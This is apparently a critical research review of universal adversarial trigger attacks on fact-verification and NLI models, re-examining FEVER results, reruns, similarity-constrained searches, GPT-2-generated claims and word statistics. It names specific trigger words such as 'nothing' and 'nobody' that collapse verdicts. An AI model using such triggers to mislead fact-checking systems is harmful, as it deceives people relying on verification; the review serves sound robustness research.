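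By the same reasoning, NEI → SUPPORTS looks even weaker than it does in the table. One of its ten words, "nothing", lowers F1 to 0.638, but the other nine average 0.810, compared with 0.817 when there is no trigger. Nine of the ten best words that the search found for this direction therefore had almost no effect, and the possible reuse of the validation claims could account for much of the effect that remains.

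Atanasova and colleagues also measured perplexity with a RoBERTa language model, to see how odd the claims looked after the insertion. They report an overall rise from 11.92 to 12.96. But 11.92 is lower than the starting figure for each of the three classes (12.22, 12.14 and 14.29), so it can't be their average. The plain average of the three is 12.88, which would make the rise negligible. Perplexity also varies greatly from claim to claim, with reported spreads of 37 to 93, so average perplexity is poorly suited to detecting one strange word.

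### What the F1 scores measure

The F1 scores show how often the verifier abandons the correct verdict. They don't show whether it adopts the verdict that the attacker wanted.

The word "nothing" makes this clear. It appears among the best words for NEI → REFUTES and also among the best for NEI → SUPPORTS, with an F1 of 0.638 both times. It would be strange if one word pushed NEI claims equally well towards two opposite verdicts. What happened is simpler: putting the same word in front of the same claims produces the same predictions, whatever the attacker was aiming for, so the two entries report a single result twice. (The two entries have different perplexities, which is odd if the texts are identical, and the researchers don't explain it.)

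Suppose a verifier recognises 47 of 100 NEI claims after the insertion, which gives an F1 of about 0.64 if there are no false positives. The other 53 claims could all have become REFUTES, all SUPPORTS, or any mixture of the two, and the F1 for NEI would be the same. For an attacker aiming for SUPPORTS, the success rate on these 100 claims could be anywhere from 0 to 53 percent.

"Nothing" almost certainly moves claims towards REFUTES, since it works so well in that direction on supported claims. Its entry on the NEI → SUPPORTS list would then be a failed attack that looks like a success. Similarly, "neither" scored 0.047 on the SUPPORTS → NEI list, but it's a negation, so the verifier may have labelled many of those claims REFUTES. If so, part of the apparent weakness in SUPPORTS → NEI is the SUPPORTS → REFUTES weakness counted a second time.

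The asymmetry holds despite this criticism, at least for refuted claims. Some claims that lost their REFUTES verdict may have become NEI instead of SUPPORTS, so the drop of 0.097 is an upper bound on how often the triggers made refuted claims look supported. The drop of 0.878 for supported claims is likewise an upper bound on how often the triggers made them look refuted, and checking it requires knowing which verdicts replaced SUPPORTS.

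### A rerun on a second verifier

*Comparative Study of NLP Adversarial Attack Frameworks*, an unreviewed student report by Lavrinovics from the University of Copenhagen, describes a small experiment on DistilBERT, a lightweight relative of RoBERTa. He trained the model on 7,500 FEVER claims per class and tested it on 450 per class. The search produced the trigger "emia nothing segments". Removing "emia" by hand made the attack stronger, so he put "nothing segments" in front of claims from all three classes.

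| Correct verdict | Precision before → after | Recall before → after | F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 0.77 → 0.71 | 0.79 → 0.01 | 0.78 → 0.02 |
| NEI | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.32 | 0.66 → 0.43 |
| REFUTES | 0.80 → 0.35 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.50 |

The verifier recognised more refuted claims with the trigger than without it because it now labelled most claims REFUTES. Its precision and recall imply that it gave this verdict to about 340 of the 1,350 claims before the attack and about 1,130 afterwards. They also imply that well over 90 percent of the supported claims became REFUTES and only a handful became NEI. One of the supported claims whose verdict changed was that *The Endless River*, released in 2014, is Pink Floyd's final studio album.

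This also shows why a drop in F1 needs careful interpretation. F1 for REFUTES fell from 0.68 to 0.50 even though recall rose, because precision fell sharply. If an attacker adds a trigger only to refuted claims, precision doesn't fall, and a word like "nothing" would make the verifier look more accurate on those claims.

Lavrinovics compared the trigger with TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms and tailors the changes to each input. TextFooler reduced F1 to 0.06 for SUPPORTS, 0.35 for NEI and 0.23 for REFUTES. Refuted claims, which resisted the fixed trigger phrase, are therefore still vulnerable to tailored changes, although some of TextFooler's rewrites changed the meaning.

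He also tried "recipe cried summarized", three words that occur disproportionately with NEI in his training data. With this trigger, the verifier labeled almost every claim NEI. This is a hint that an attacker can deliberately push a verifier to NEI without a gradient search. The evidence is a single phrase he noticed while inspecting his results, so I would not put much weight on it.

The rerun reproduces the original's main result, that adding "nothing" in front of a supported claim can nearly eliminate the SUPPORTS verdict. It's weaker evidence than the original because Lavrinovics searched and tested on the same 1,350 claims, edited the trigger by hand, and attacked a verifier that was noticeably worse to begin with. He also warns of possible flaws in his method. Atanasova's thesis reprints the original figures, so it isn't a second confirmation.

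### How far the results extend

Atanasova and colleagues attacked one architecture trained on one dataset. The spreads in their table measure variation between trigger words, so they don't show how much the results would change if someone retrained the same model from a different random seed. This matters little for SUPPORTS → REFUTES, since ten words all had a huge effect and DistilBERT behaved similarly. But retraining might well reverse the order of results as close as 0.749 and 0.715 on refuted claims.

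One added word might also matter less in a long sentence from a politician's speech than in a FEVER claim. One could test this by splitting the FEVER results by claim length.

More seriously, the researchers report no results for random words, the baseline that nearly matched the gradient search in most directions on SNLI.

The results partly make up for the missing comparison. If about seven of the SUPPORTS → NEI words left F1 near 0.85, then adding a word to a supported claim does not normally change the verdict, and "only" and "nothing" must have a more specific effect. The nine harmless NEI → SUPPORTS words are consistent with this. But a search selected these words, so they aren't a random sample and can't show how rare the strong words are. Their rarity matters because an attacker would hardly need gradients if one English word in fifty worked as well as "nothing". Testing a few hundred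 random words on the supported claims would measure this and take little compute.

The last limit is that the verifier always received the correct evidence sentences for supported and refuted claims. Leite and colleagues use the same setup and describe it as simulating a perfect retriever. Real retrievers make mistakes, and verifiers don't always detect them. Atanasova gave a RoBERTa verifier trained on FEVER the closest-matching evidence from a different claim, so the right answer was always NEI, but the verifier answered NEI only 82 percent of the time. A trigger might have more influence when the evidence is irrelevant, because the verifier then has only the claim to rely on.

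*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites claims to disrupt search, retrieval and reasoning in fact-checking systems built on large language models. The attack reduced accuracy from 78.7 to 53.7 percent without access to the model's internals or the evidence sources. Its rewrites are tailored to each claim and change much more than one word, so these figures are little help in predicting how well adding "nothing" would work against a system that has to find its own evidence.

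## Whether the correct verdict survives the trigger: similarity scores and human judgement

Putting "never" in front of a supported claim may make REFUTES the correct verdict. Atanasova and colleagues raise this problem with their own triggers. They say "none" has this effect, and they suspect that their best triggers succeed partly for this reason. They didn't have people relabel the claims after adding the triggers, so nobody knows how much of the fall in F1 on supported claims, from 0.938 to 0.060, comes from actual errors by the verifier.

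### What an added word does to the claim

For example, the correct verdict for the claim "Romani have moved to the Americas" is SUPPORTS, given the evidence "Since the 19th century, some Romani have also migrated to the Americas."

Adding "nobody" gives "nobody Romani have moved to the Americas". The verb is wrong, but most readers would take this to mean that no Romani person has moved there. This reverses the original meaning, so a verifier that answers REFUTES is correct.

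"Only Romani have moved to the Americas" is good English, but the word "only" means the claim now also implies that nobody else moved there. The evidence doesn't mention other peoples, so on the evidence alone the correct verdict is now NEI.

"Every" also makes the claim cover all Romani. The evidence uses "some", which people usually take to mean "not all", although strictly it is compatible with all of them having moved. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether the label should be REFUTES or NEI.

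Many FEVER claims begin with a name, and the same words affect these claims differently. "Only" still changes the scope, as in "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination". But "every Cyprus is a major tourist destination" and "nobody Cyprus is a major tourist destination" are ungrammatical, though a reader might guess that the second was meant to deny something. They could ignore the stray word and keep SUPPORTS, or decide that the text no longer makes a claim. The objection is therefore partly overstated, because many of the flipped verdicts probably concern ungrammatical text for which no verdict is clearly correct.

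FEVER's designers chose the strict option, since their score for attacks penalises ungrammatical claims as well as mislabelled ones. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues show in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* that this penalty can reverse a ranking. Their paraphrasing attack, which swapped in related words and then translated the claim into another language and back, had the highest raw score, at 65.64 percent. Only 34 percent of a sample of its claims met both requirements, so its final score was 22.32 percent, about half the score of unaltered FEVER claims. By this standard, putting "nothing" in front of claims would score close to zero however many verdicts it flipped.

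They also handled negation more simply, by changing the label along with the claim. In FEVER, the claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed *Bullitt* has the label REFUTES, because he produced it. When one of their rules inserted "not" after the verb, they relabelled the result SUPPORTS. This works because each rule matches a known sentence pattern, so its effect on the verdict is predictable, unlike the effect of putting "nothing" in front of an arbitrary claim.

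### A second loss for similarity

Atanasova and colleagues tried to keep the label fixed by changing the search. They added a second model, a RoBERTa model trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 0 to 5. The search then looks for a word that pushes the verifier towards the target class while keeping the altered claim similar to the original:

$$\underset{w\in\mathcal{V}}{\arg\min}\ \left([e_w-e_\alpha]^{\top}\nabla_{e_\alpha}\mathcal{L}+[o_w-o_\alpha]^{\top}\nabla_{o_\alpha}\mathcal{L}'\right)$$

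The first term is the HotFlip estimate for the verifier's loss ℒ, with α as the current trigger. The second term is the same estimate for ℒ′, which is low when the similarity model gives the original and altered claims a score near 5. The vectors *e* are the verifier's embeddings, and the vectors *o* are the similarity model's. The formula adds two numbers for each word, so the models must share a vocabulary but can have different embedding spaces.

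The printed formula leaves out the weights. Atanasova and colleagues rescaled each loss to lie between 0 and 1, then gave the verifier's loss a weight of 0.6 and the similarity loss a weight of 0.4. With equal weights, the search tended to keep its starting token in every epoch. Some invented estimates show why:

| Candidate | Change in verifier loss | Change in similarity loss | Verifier loss only | Equal weights | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
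|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "nothing" | −0.6 | +1.0 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| "every" | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.50 | +0.05 | −0.06 |

The search selects the token with the lowest combined score. If the score uses only the verifier's loss, the search selects "nothing". With equal weights on the verifier's loss and similarity, either word reduces similarity by more than it improves the verifier's loss, so the search keeps the starting token. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it selects "every".

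The published paper's abstract and introduction describe the second model as an NLI model whose entailment loss the search minimises, but the methods section and appendix describe the similarity model. The two would constrain the search quite differently. If the evidence entails the original claim and the original claim entails the altered one, the evidence also entails the altered claim, so SUPPORTS remains correct. For REFUTES to be preserved, the altered claim must entail the original, and NEI is safe only if the two claims are equivalent. A similarity score has no direction and doesn't guarantee entailment either way.

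### What the constraint costs

The second loss made the attack much weaker. These are Atanasova and colleagues' averages over the ten best words in each direction:

| Correct verdict → target | F1 without trigger | F1, verifier loss only | F1, both losses | Similarity, verifier loss only | Similarity, both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS → REFUTES | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 | 4.270 | 4.629 |
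| SUPPORTS → NEI | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 | 4.502 | 4.722 |
| REFUTES → SUPPORTS | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 | 4.738 | 4.814 |
| REFUTES → NEI | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 | 4.795 | 4.855 |
| NEI → REFUTES | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 | 4.378 | 4.894 |
| NEI → SUPPORTS | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 | 4.832 | 4.800 |
| Overall | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 | 4.586 | 4.786 |

The average drop in F1 shrank from 0.264 to 0.103. For NEI → SUPPORTS the attack stopped working, since the verifier did slightly better with the triggers than without them. Similarity rose in the other five directions. Claims without a trigger have an average similarity score of 5.139, above the nominal maximum of 5, so the loss of similarity is a little larger than a comparison with 5 would suggest.

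Even the remaining effect on supported claims depends heavily on a negation. The most effective word for SUPPORTS → REFUTES is now "never", which lowers F1 to 0.048. The ten words average 0.702, so the other nine average 0.775. "Never" alone accounts for well over a third of the average drop in that direction.

"Never" got through because the objective adds the two losses instead of setting a minimum similarity, so a large enough effect on the verifier can pay for any change in meaning. A minimum would remove "never", but it wouldn't solve the problem, as these words in front of supported claims show:

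| Word | Search that found it | F1 on supported claims | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "neither" | Verifier loss only | 0.047 | 3.901 |
| "never" | Both losses | 0.048 | 4.267 |
| "nothing" | Verifier loss only | 0.017 | 4.286 |
| "every" | Both losses | 0.637 | 4.612 |
| "only" | Verifier loss only | 0.014 | 4.628 |
| "always" | Both losses | 0.299 | 4.774 |
| "investors" | Both losses | 0.696 | 4.920 |
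| "didn" | Both losses | 0.719 | 4.986 |

A cutoff of 4.5 would exclude the three clear negations but keep "only", "every" and "always", all of which can change a claim's scope. It would also keep "didn", a fragment of "didn't" that has the highest similarity in the table. The score seems to measure mainly how much a word disturbs the sentence, which is a poor guide to whether the verdict changes.

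The table also suggests that the second loss was not the only reason negations became rarer. "Nothing" lowered F1 more than "never" and had a slightly higher similarity. Yet it can't be among the ten words that the combined search kept for SUPPORTS → REFUTES, or it would have ranked first. The search probably missed it, since it started from a mask token instead of "a" and its gradient estimate is less reliable for distant words. This isn't certain, because words can rank differently by F1 than by average loss. Something similar happened with NEI → REFUTES, where the combined search found "only", with an F1 of 0.562, while the strongest word from the unconstrained search was "Only", at 0.624.

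The paper is inconsistent about how many negations remain among the 18 words that are the three best for each direction. The count is one in the main text and two in the appendix. "Never" is clearly a negation, and the second is probably "didn", because the count of eight negations for the unconstrained search is correct only if "only" is excluded. The main text also names "nowhere" as one of those eight, but it isn't on the list. Atanasova's thesis and *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* both reprint the study and repeat the count of one.

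The result for "investors" may be the most convincing. No sensible reading of "investors Cyprus is a major tourist destination" makes the claim false, so a reader would either ignore the extra word or reject the text. Assuming no false positives, an F1 of 0.696 means the verifier still correctly labels about 53 percent of supported claims, compared with 88 percent without the word. This is a real weakness, but the drop is far smaller than the near-total collapse caused by "nothing", and the verifier may be sensitive to noise in general.

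### Writing a new claim around the trigger

Even when a trigger word doesn't change a claim's meaning, it usually makes the sentence ungrammatical, so Atanasova and colleagues had GPT-2 write new claims containing the triggers. They fine-tuned a separate GPT-2 model on FEVER for each correct verdict, which took about 31 hours per model.

For one supported claim, GPT-2 received the five triggers "foreign, biggest, major, every, friends" and the evidence "Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean." It generated "Cyprus is a major tourist destination." This kept the trigger "major", as the first filter required. The second filter, an NLI model trained on SNLI, then had to assign the claim the intended label.

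The design resembles an earlier system described in *TMLab* (Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka, 2019), which also gave GPT-2 a list of target words and some context. Its claims won first prize among the attacks in FEVER 2.0, a competition in which teams built fact verification systems and then tried to break them. People labelled those claims and added the evidence by hand, whereas Atanasova and colleagues used the NLI filter to label theirs.

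The filter is a weak point because the trigger words can mislead it too. When Wallace and colleagues added "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis, one of the SNLI models they attacked classified nearly every entailment pair as a contradiction. If the intended label is REFUTES, a filter with the same bias would accept claims that contain a negation even when the evidence doesn't contradict them. If the intended label is SUPPORTS, it would reject true claims containing "only" or "nobody", which are the claims most likely to fool the verifier.

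SNLI models may also transfer poorly to FEVER, since one scored barely above guessing there. Atanasova and colleagues don't report their filter's accuracy, but people later labelled the generated claims and often disagreed with the intended labels. The macro F1 between the human and intended labels was 0.566 for claims written with the original triggers and 0.607 for those written with triggers from the combined search. If all these claims had passed the filter, as the description of the method implies, it let through many with the wrong label.

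### What the annotators found

The human evaluation covered 156 claims for each of the two sets of triggers, with 52 intended for each verdict. Two annotators independently labelled each claim and rated its quality from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the two ratings, and a third, expert annotator settled disagreements about the label.

| Triggers | Annotated verdict | Claims | Quality | Verifier F1 |
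|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier loss only | SUPPORTS | 39 | 4.79 | 0.486 |
| | REFUTES | 32 | 4.70 | 0.494 |
| | NEI | 85 | 3.98 | 0.621 |
| | Overall | 156 | 4.33 | 0.534 |
| Both losses | SUPPORTS | 67 | 4.77 | 0.617 |
| | REFUTES | 28 | 4.68 | 0.642 |
| | NEI | 61 | 4.44 | 0.647 |
| | Overall | 156 | 4.63 | 0.635 |

The class sizes differ from the intended 52, which suggests that the verifier's F1 uses the annotators' labels. This is the right choice, because a change in a claim's meaning then doesn't count as an error by the verifier. With the original triggers, 85 of the 156 claims turned out to be NEI, so the generator missed the intended label for at least 33.

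The claims were mostly fluent. Overall quality was higher with the combined search because the "not enough info" (NEI) claims were better written and there were fewer of them. Supported and refuted claims were no better than before.

The annotators agreed much less about the labels than about quality. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.54 for quality and 0.38 for the label. Atanasova's thesis cites an agreement of 0.68 for the original FEVER labels, measured with a similar statistic.

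An alpha of 0.38 is easier to interpret as a number of disputed claims. It is defined as

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *Dₒ* is the observed rate of disagreement and *Dₑ* is the rate expected by chance. Across both sets, 34 percent of the final labels are SUPPORTS, 19 percent REFUTES and 47 percent NEI. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would disagree 63 percent of the time. The observed rate is then 0.62 × 63, or about 39 percent, so the third annotator probably had to decide roughly 120 of the 312 claims.

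If the third annotator always picked one of the two proposed labels, the first two annotators matched the final label about 80 percent of the time on average. We can hardly expect a verifier to do much better than that on these claims. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures, but 80 percent is a fairer baseline for the verifier's scores of 0.534 and 0.635 than the 0.866 it achieved on ordinary FEVER claims. Both scores are still below 80 percent.

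The difference between the two sets is also uncertain, because with 156 claims each, a gap of 0.101 is within about two standard errors of zero. The scores for refuted claims depend on only 28 and 32 examples.

### Two of the generated claims

Atanasova and colleagues print nine claims that the verifier got wrong. The claim about Cyprus repeats the evidence almost word for word and leaves out only "in the Mediterranean", so SUPPORTS is plainly the correct verdict. It is less clear that the trigger, "major", caused the error. The word is ordinary and also appears in the evidence, and nobody tested whether the verifier gets "Cyprus is a tourist destination" right.

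A doubtful example is "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", which the paper lists under REFUTES. The trigger is "against", and the evidence places Uganda in that region. The claim's meaning is unclear. If it means that Uganda opposes the region politically, the evidence doesn't cover this and the correct verdict is NEI. If it is a clumsy description of where Uganda lies, REFUTES could be defended. A verifier that answers NEI is wrong only under the second reading, and a person might well give the same answer.

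### The stated drops and the FEVER 2.0 comparison

The paper states that the verifier performs 38.4 percent worse on claims written with the original triggers and 23.8 percent worse on claims written with the triggers from the combined search. The first figure matches the tables, where F1 falls from 0.866 to 0.534, a relative loss of about 38 percent. The second doesn't match the tables, where F1 falls from 0.866 to 0.635, a loss of 23.1 points or about 27 percent in relative terms. The error makes the attack look slightly weaker than it was, but it also appears in the introduction, and people are likely to quote it.

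A more serious problem is that the comparison with FEVER 2.0 contradicts itself. Atanasova and colleagues also ran their verifier on adversarial claims from that competition and report macro F1 scores of "0.600 and 0.644", with their own claims first. Those scores imply that their claims did more damage, but in the next sentence they state that the FEVER 2.0 claims caused the larger drop. Swapping the two numbers would fix the contradiction, but then their own score would be 0.644, which matches neither 0.534 nor 0.635. The comparison therefore can't show which attack was stronger. At most, it supports the researchers' own description of the two as similar in strength.

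They add that people had selected the FEVER 2.0 claims by hand for correct labels and grammar, whereas their own method is automatic. This is only partly true of the competition. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report that the organisers checked every submitted claim and found between 65 and 85 percent of each qualifying team's claims correct. The lowest rate was for the 203 claims described in *FEVER Breaker’s Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, most of which were written by hand. Since people trying to write valid adversarial claims can get about a third of them wrong, it is not surprising that GPT-2 and an NLI filter also do badly.

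The two sets of claims are also difficult for different reasons. Many FEVER 2.0 claims required arithmetic, reasoning about dates, or combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, and a verifier can fail on those even if it is not vulnerable to particular words.

The drop from 0.866 can't be attributed to the triggers, because Atanasova and colleagues report no scores for claims that their generator wrote around five random words. A FEVER 2.0 result shows that GPT-2 text can be hard for verifiers even without triggers. Thorne and colleagues give separate figures for 44 valid claims that Niewiński and colleagues' system wrote without searching for triggers, and eight fact verification systems labelled only 41 percent of them correctly on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with Atanasova and colleagues' results, because the eight systems had to find their own evidence and the claims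 often combined information from several pages.

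## Corpus statistics on the words that predict a verdict

The leading explanation for why triggers work is that some words in the training claims are correlated with one verdict, and a verifier learns to predict that verdict from the word without checking the evidence. A trigger adds such a word to a claim whose correct verdict is different. Some support for this explanation comes from FEVER, but the most direct tests come from natural language inference (NLI).

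### What a model can predict from the claim alone

A claim-only classifier receives the claim and no evidence. It could do no better than guess if verdicts depended only on how the claim compares with the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained one from BERT, the Google language model on which RoBERTa is based. It labelled 61.7 percent of FEVER's development claims correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same answer.

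The paper compares the score of a model that sees no evidence with 69.7 percent for NSMN, then a leading FEVER system, and 52.1 percent for an older verifier. The second comparison makes verifiers look worse than they are. The 52.1 percent matches the original FEVER baseline's score when it had to find its own evidence, and that baseline did far better with the annotators' evidence. The gap between the older verifier and the model without evidence therefore reflects poor retrieval as much as giveaway phrases.

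The classifier may also use facts from BERT's pretraining on Wikipedia, such as the awards that *Schindler's List* won. Schuster and colleagues checked this with InferSent, an older sentence model, which scored 57.3 percent with pretrained word vectors and 54.1 percent with random ones. Random vectors contain no knowledge of the world, so most of InferSent's advantage over guessing must come from patterns in the FEVER claims. BERT contains far more knowledge than word vectors do, though, so more of its 61.7 percent may come from memorized facts.

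### Measuring how strongly a phrase predicts a verdict

The obvious measure is *p(l | w)*, the share of a phrase's occurrences that have the label *l*. It has a flaw: a phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, gets a perfect 1. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information (LMI):

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\cdot\log\left(\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}\right)$$

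Here *p(l)* is the label's overall share, and *p(w, l)* is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are phrase *w* with label *l*. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is zero when the phrase and label are independent. LMI multiplies PMI by *p(w, l)*, so a phrase must be both common and informative to rank high.

For "did not" and REFUTES, *p(l | w)* is 0.83. About 20.5 percent of the training claims are refuted, so REFUTES is about four times as likely as usual when the phrase appears, and the PMI is ln(0.83/0.205), or 1.40. The reported LMI of 1,478 millionths implies that *p(w, l)* is about 0.00106, or around 1,300 occurrences in the 1.2 million word pairs that FEVER's training claims should contain. A phrase that occurs once, in a refuted claim, has a higher PMI of 1.59, but its LMI is about 1.3 millionths.

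These are the ten top-ranked phrases for each verdict in the training data, with *p(l | w)* in brackets:

| Rank | REFUTES | SUPPORTS | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | did not (0.83) | united states (0.64) | worked with (0.40) |
| 2 | yet to (0.90) | least one (0.90) | s name (0.59) |
| 3 | does not (0.78) | at least (0.72) | award winning (0.52) |
| 4 | refused to (0.87) | person who (0.90) | wyatt earp (0.42) |
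| 5 | failed to (0.88) | stars actor (0.86) | finished college (0.68) |
| 6 | only ever (0.86) | won award (0.80) | and it (0.42) |
| 7 | incapable being (0.89) | american actor (0.79) | will ferrell (0.46) |
| 8 | to be (0.50) | starred movie (0.88) | can be (0.35) |
| 9 | unable to (0.88) | from united (0.82) | and he (0.38) |
| 10 | not have (0.78) | from america (0.89) | tim rice (0.41) |

(The count seems to skip some short words, so "incapable being" is probably "incapable of being".)

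The same score indicates a weaker link to the verdict for SUPPORTS than for REFUTES, because SUPPORTS is the correct verdict for 55 percent of FEVER's training claims. For example, "yet to" scores 0.90 for REFUTES and "least one" scores 0.90 for SUPPORTS. After adjusting for the base rates, "yet to" is about 35 times as common in refuted claims as in the rest, while "least one" is only about 7 times as common in supported claims as in the rest. The NEI phrases are even weaker predictors, and three of the ten are people's names that never occur in the development claims.

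The phrases that predict REFUTES carry over to new claims very well. The probability of REFUTES given "did not" rises from 0.83 in the training set to 0.90 in the development set, but the link is the same strength. The development set has equal numbers of each verdict, and this change in base rate alone would produce the increase.

Schuster and colleagues attribute the negations to the way annotators altered claims to make false ones. Negating a claim such as "Schindler's List received an award" is the easiest way to make it false, and an annotator who does this hundreds of times leaves a pattern. FEVER's designers had tried to discourage "not", but this may have led annotators to use other negations, such as "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to". The SUPPORTS phrases may have a similar origin. Annotators also made claims more general, and "at least one" or "a person who" turns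 a specific fact into a vaguer one that the evidence still supports.

Schuster and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 top-ranked phrases for each verdict could reveal the label of 34.3 percent of refuted claims, 32.8 percent of supported claims and 16.2 percent of NEI claims in the development set.

### A test set where the phrases are useless

A claim-only classifier shows that the claims contain clues. It doesn't show that a verifier with access to evidence relies on them. To find out, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set, in which the same claim is correct with one piece of evidence and incorrect with another. They started with a claim and its evidence, wrote a second pair with the same verdict but a contrary fact, and then swapped the evidence between the two pairs, as in this example (with the evidence paraphrased):

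| Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | His Lakers career lasted 13 seasons. | REFUTES |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | REFUTES |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | The Giants were his only team. | SUPPORTS |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | His Lakers career lasted 13 seasons. | SUPPORTS |

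The phrase "did not" now occurs once with each verdict. The same is true of every other phrase in a claim, so *p(l | w)* is always 0.5 and a classifier given only the claim can do no better than chance. The full set has 956 claim-evidence pairs, built from 239 originals, and leaves out the "not enough info" (NEI) label. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended verdict 94 percent of the time.

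All three verifiers did much worse on the newly written pairs than on ordinary supported and refuted claims. NSMN fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent, BERT from 86.2 to 58.3 percent, and ESIM, an older model also used for NLI, from 80.8 to 55.9 percent.

I don't think giveaway phrases explain the whole fall. Many of the pairs use invented evidence, such as a sentence that makes Tim Roth an American actor, and a model that relies on what it learned from Wikipedia over the evidence provided will fail on these however the claim is worded. The originals were also all claims that NSMN had labelled correctly, which favours claims whose wording points to the right verdict, and swapping the evidence lowers accuracy most on those. The scores also leave out the originals, so the scored pairs aren't perfectly balanced, and a verifier that relied only on phrases could score below 50 percent.

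Later tests found smaller drops. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) trained each of their verifiers five times and tested them on a newer release of the symmetric data. BERT scored 86.9 percent on FEVER and 74.8 percent on the symmetric data, while RoBERTa scored 88.1 and 78.3 percent. They say every claim has one passage that supports it and one that refutes it, so their data presumably included the easier original pairs. RoBERTa is the kind of model that Atanasova and colleagues attacked, and its loss of ten points suggests that it uses the evidence for most ordinary claims. Yet the trigger "nothing" made RoBERTa miss nearly every supported claim. The two results are compatible if a strong cue can override evidence that the model would otherwise use.

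### Does the verifier understand the negation?

There is a more charitable explanation for words like "nothing". Perhaps the verifier reads the word as a negation, compares the negated claim with the evidence and correctly answers REFUTES. Supported claims can't separate this from the giveaway account, because both predict the same answer. The other two classes can:

| Correct verdict before "nothing" | If the verifier negates the claim | If the word simply signals REFUTES |
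|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | REFUTES | REFUTES |
| REFUTES | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |
| NEI | NEI | REFUTES |

The results on FEVER fit the last column much better. With "nothing segments" in front of the claims, Lavrinovics's DistilBERT verifier correctly classified more of the refuted claims than before and less than half as many of the NEI claims. A verifier that handled the negation correctly would have moved many refuted claims to SUPPORTS. Atanasova and colleagues' search also suggests that negation does not reverse verdicts. If it did, "nothing" should have been an excellent trigger for turning REFUTES into SUPPORTS, but the three best words were "some", "Sometimes" and "Some".

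This matters for the dispute over whether the correct verdict survives a trigger, because a verifier can give the right answer to a negated claim for a bad reason, and it would then give the same answer when the evidence called for the opposite one. The result is tentative, since Lavrinovics ran one small experiment and many of the altered claims were ungrammatical. But it is the most direct indication on FEVER that the word affects the verdict independently of the evidence.

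### Triggers and word statistics in NLI

In NLI, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its PMI with each label, then checked where the triggers from their gradient search ranked. All ten triggers aimed at contradiction were above the 97th percentile, with "nobody" at the top. Eight of the ten aimed at neutral were above the 98th.

The link is much weaker for entailment, where five of the ten words fell below the 85th percentile and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd. The entailment triggers were also the least effective. The statistics match the successful attacks better than the failures, which would be expected if the search returns more or less arbitrary words when no strong cue exists.

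Wallace and colleagues also chose triggers without using a gradient, by taking the words with the highest PMI for contradiction and putting them in front of entailment hypotheses. One model's accuracy fell from 89.46 percent to 2.26 percent with "no", 1.45 percent with "tv" and 3.77 percent with "naked". I find "tv" the most revealing because it isn't a negation. Many SNLI premises describe people outdoors, so annotators who needed a false hypothesis may often have written that someone was watching television, which would have led the model to associate "tv" with contradiction.

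A word's effect could still come from mere oddness, since any stray word at the start of a sentence is unusual. The random baseline described earlier couldn't settle this, because it kept the most damaging of the words it sampled. Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, compared triggers with random words on ELECTRA, a relative of BERT:

| Correct label | No added word | Random words | Triggers |
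|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23% | 71.20% | 25.78% |
| Neutral | 86.70% | 83.98% | 25.76% |
| Contradiction | 91.06% | 91.57% | 83.63% |

Oddness accounts for 19 of the 64 points lost on entailment and hardly any of the loss on neutral. Triggers and random words also differ in how often they appear in a single class. In SNLI, 96 percent of the occurrences of the trigger "nobody" are in contradictions, while only 47 percent of the occurrences of the random word "diners" are in its most common class.

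The clearest sign that models ignore the premise comes from *MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021), which searched for triggers without any real data. The method first generated word sequences that the model confidently assigned to one class, then looked for a word that changed the model's answer on them. One version generated only hypotheses, with no premises, and still found "zebras", which cut an ESIM model's accuracy on real entailment examples from 91 percent to 0.5 percent. The best word from a search with both texts, "nobody", cut it to 0.06 percent. If the model's response to these words depended much on the premise, the hypothesis-only search should have done far worse.

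Singla and colleagues also report that the words in their generated sequences have very high PMI with their class. The examples they list are around the 99th percentile, but the averages for SNLI are between the 68th and 71st, and random words would average the 50th. The words that a model associates with contradiction therefore overlap only partly with those that the corpus statistics associate with it.

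### Where the statistics explain less

In other tasks, words chosen from corpus statistics make weaker triggers than those found by gradient search. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, attacked a classifier that detects unfair clauses in online terms of service. Inserting the eight words with the highest LMI for "fair" cut its accuracy on unfair clauses from 80 to about 60 percent. The eight words with the highest PMI cut it only to about 76 percent, probably because PMI favours rare words. An eight-token trigger from a gradient search cut it to 16.9 percent. An attacker with the training data but not the model could therefore do some damage, but much less than one with white-box access.

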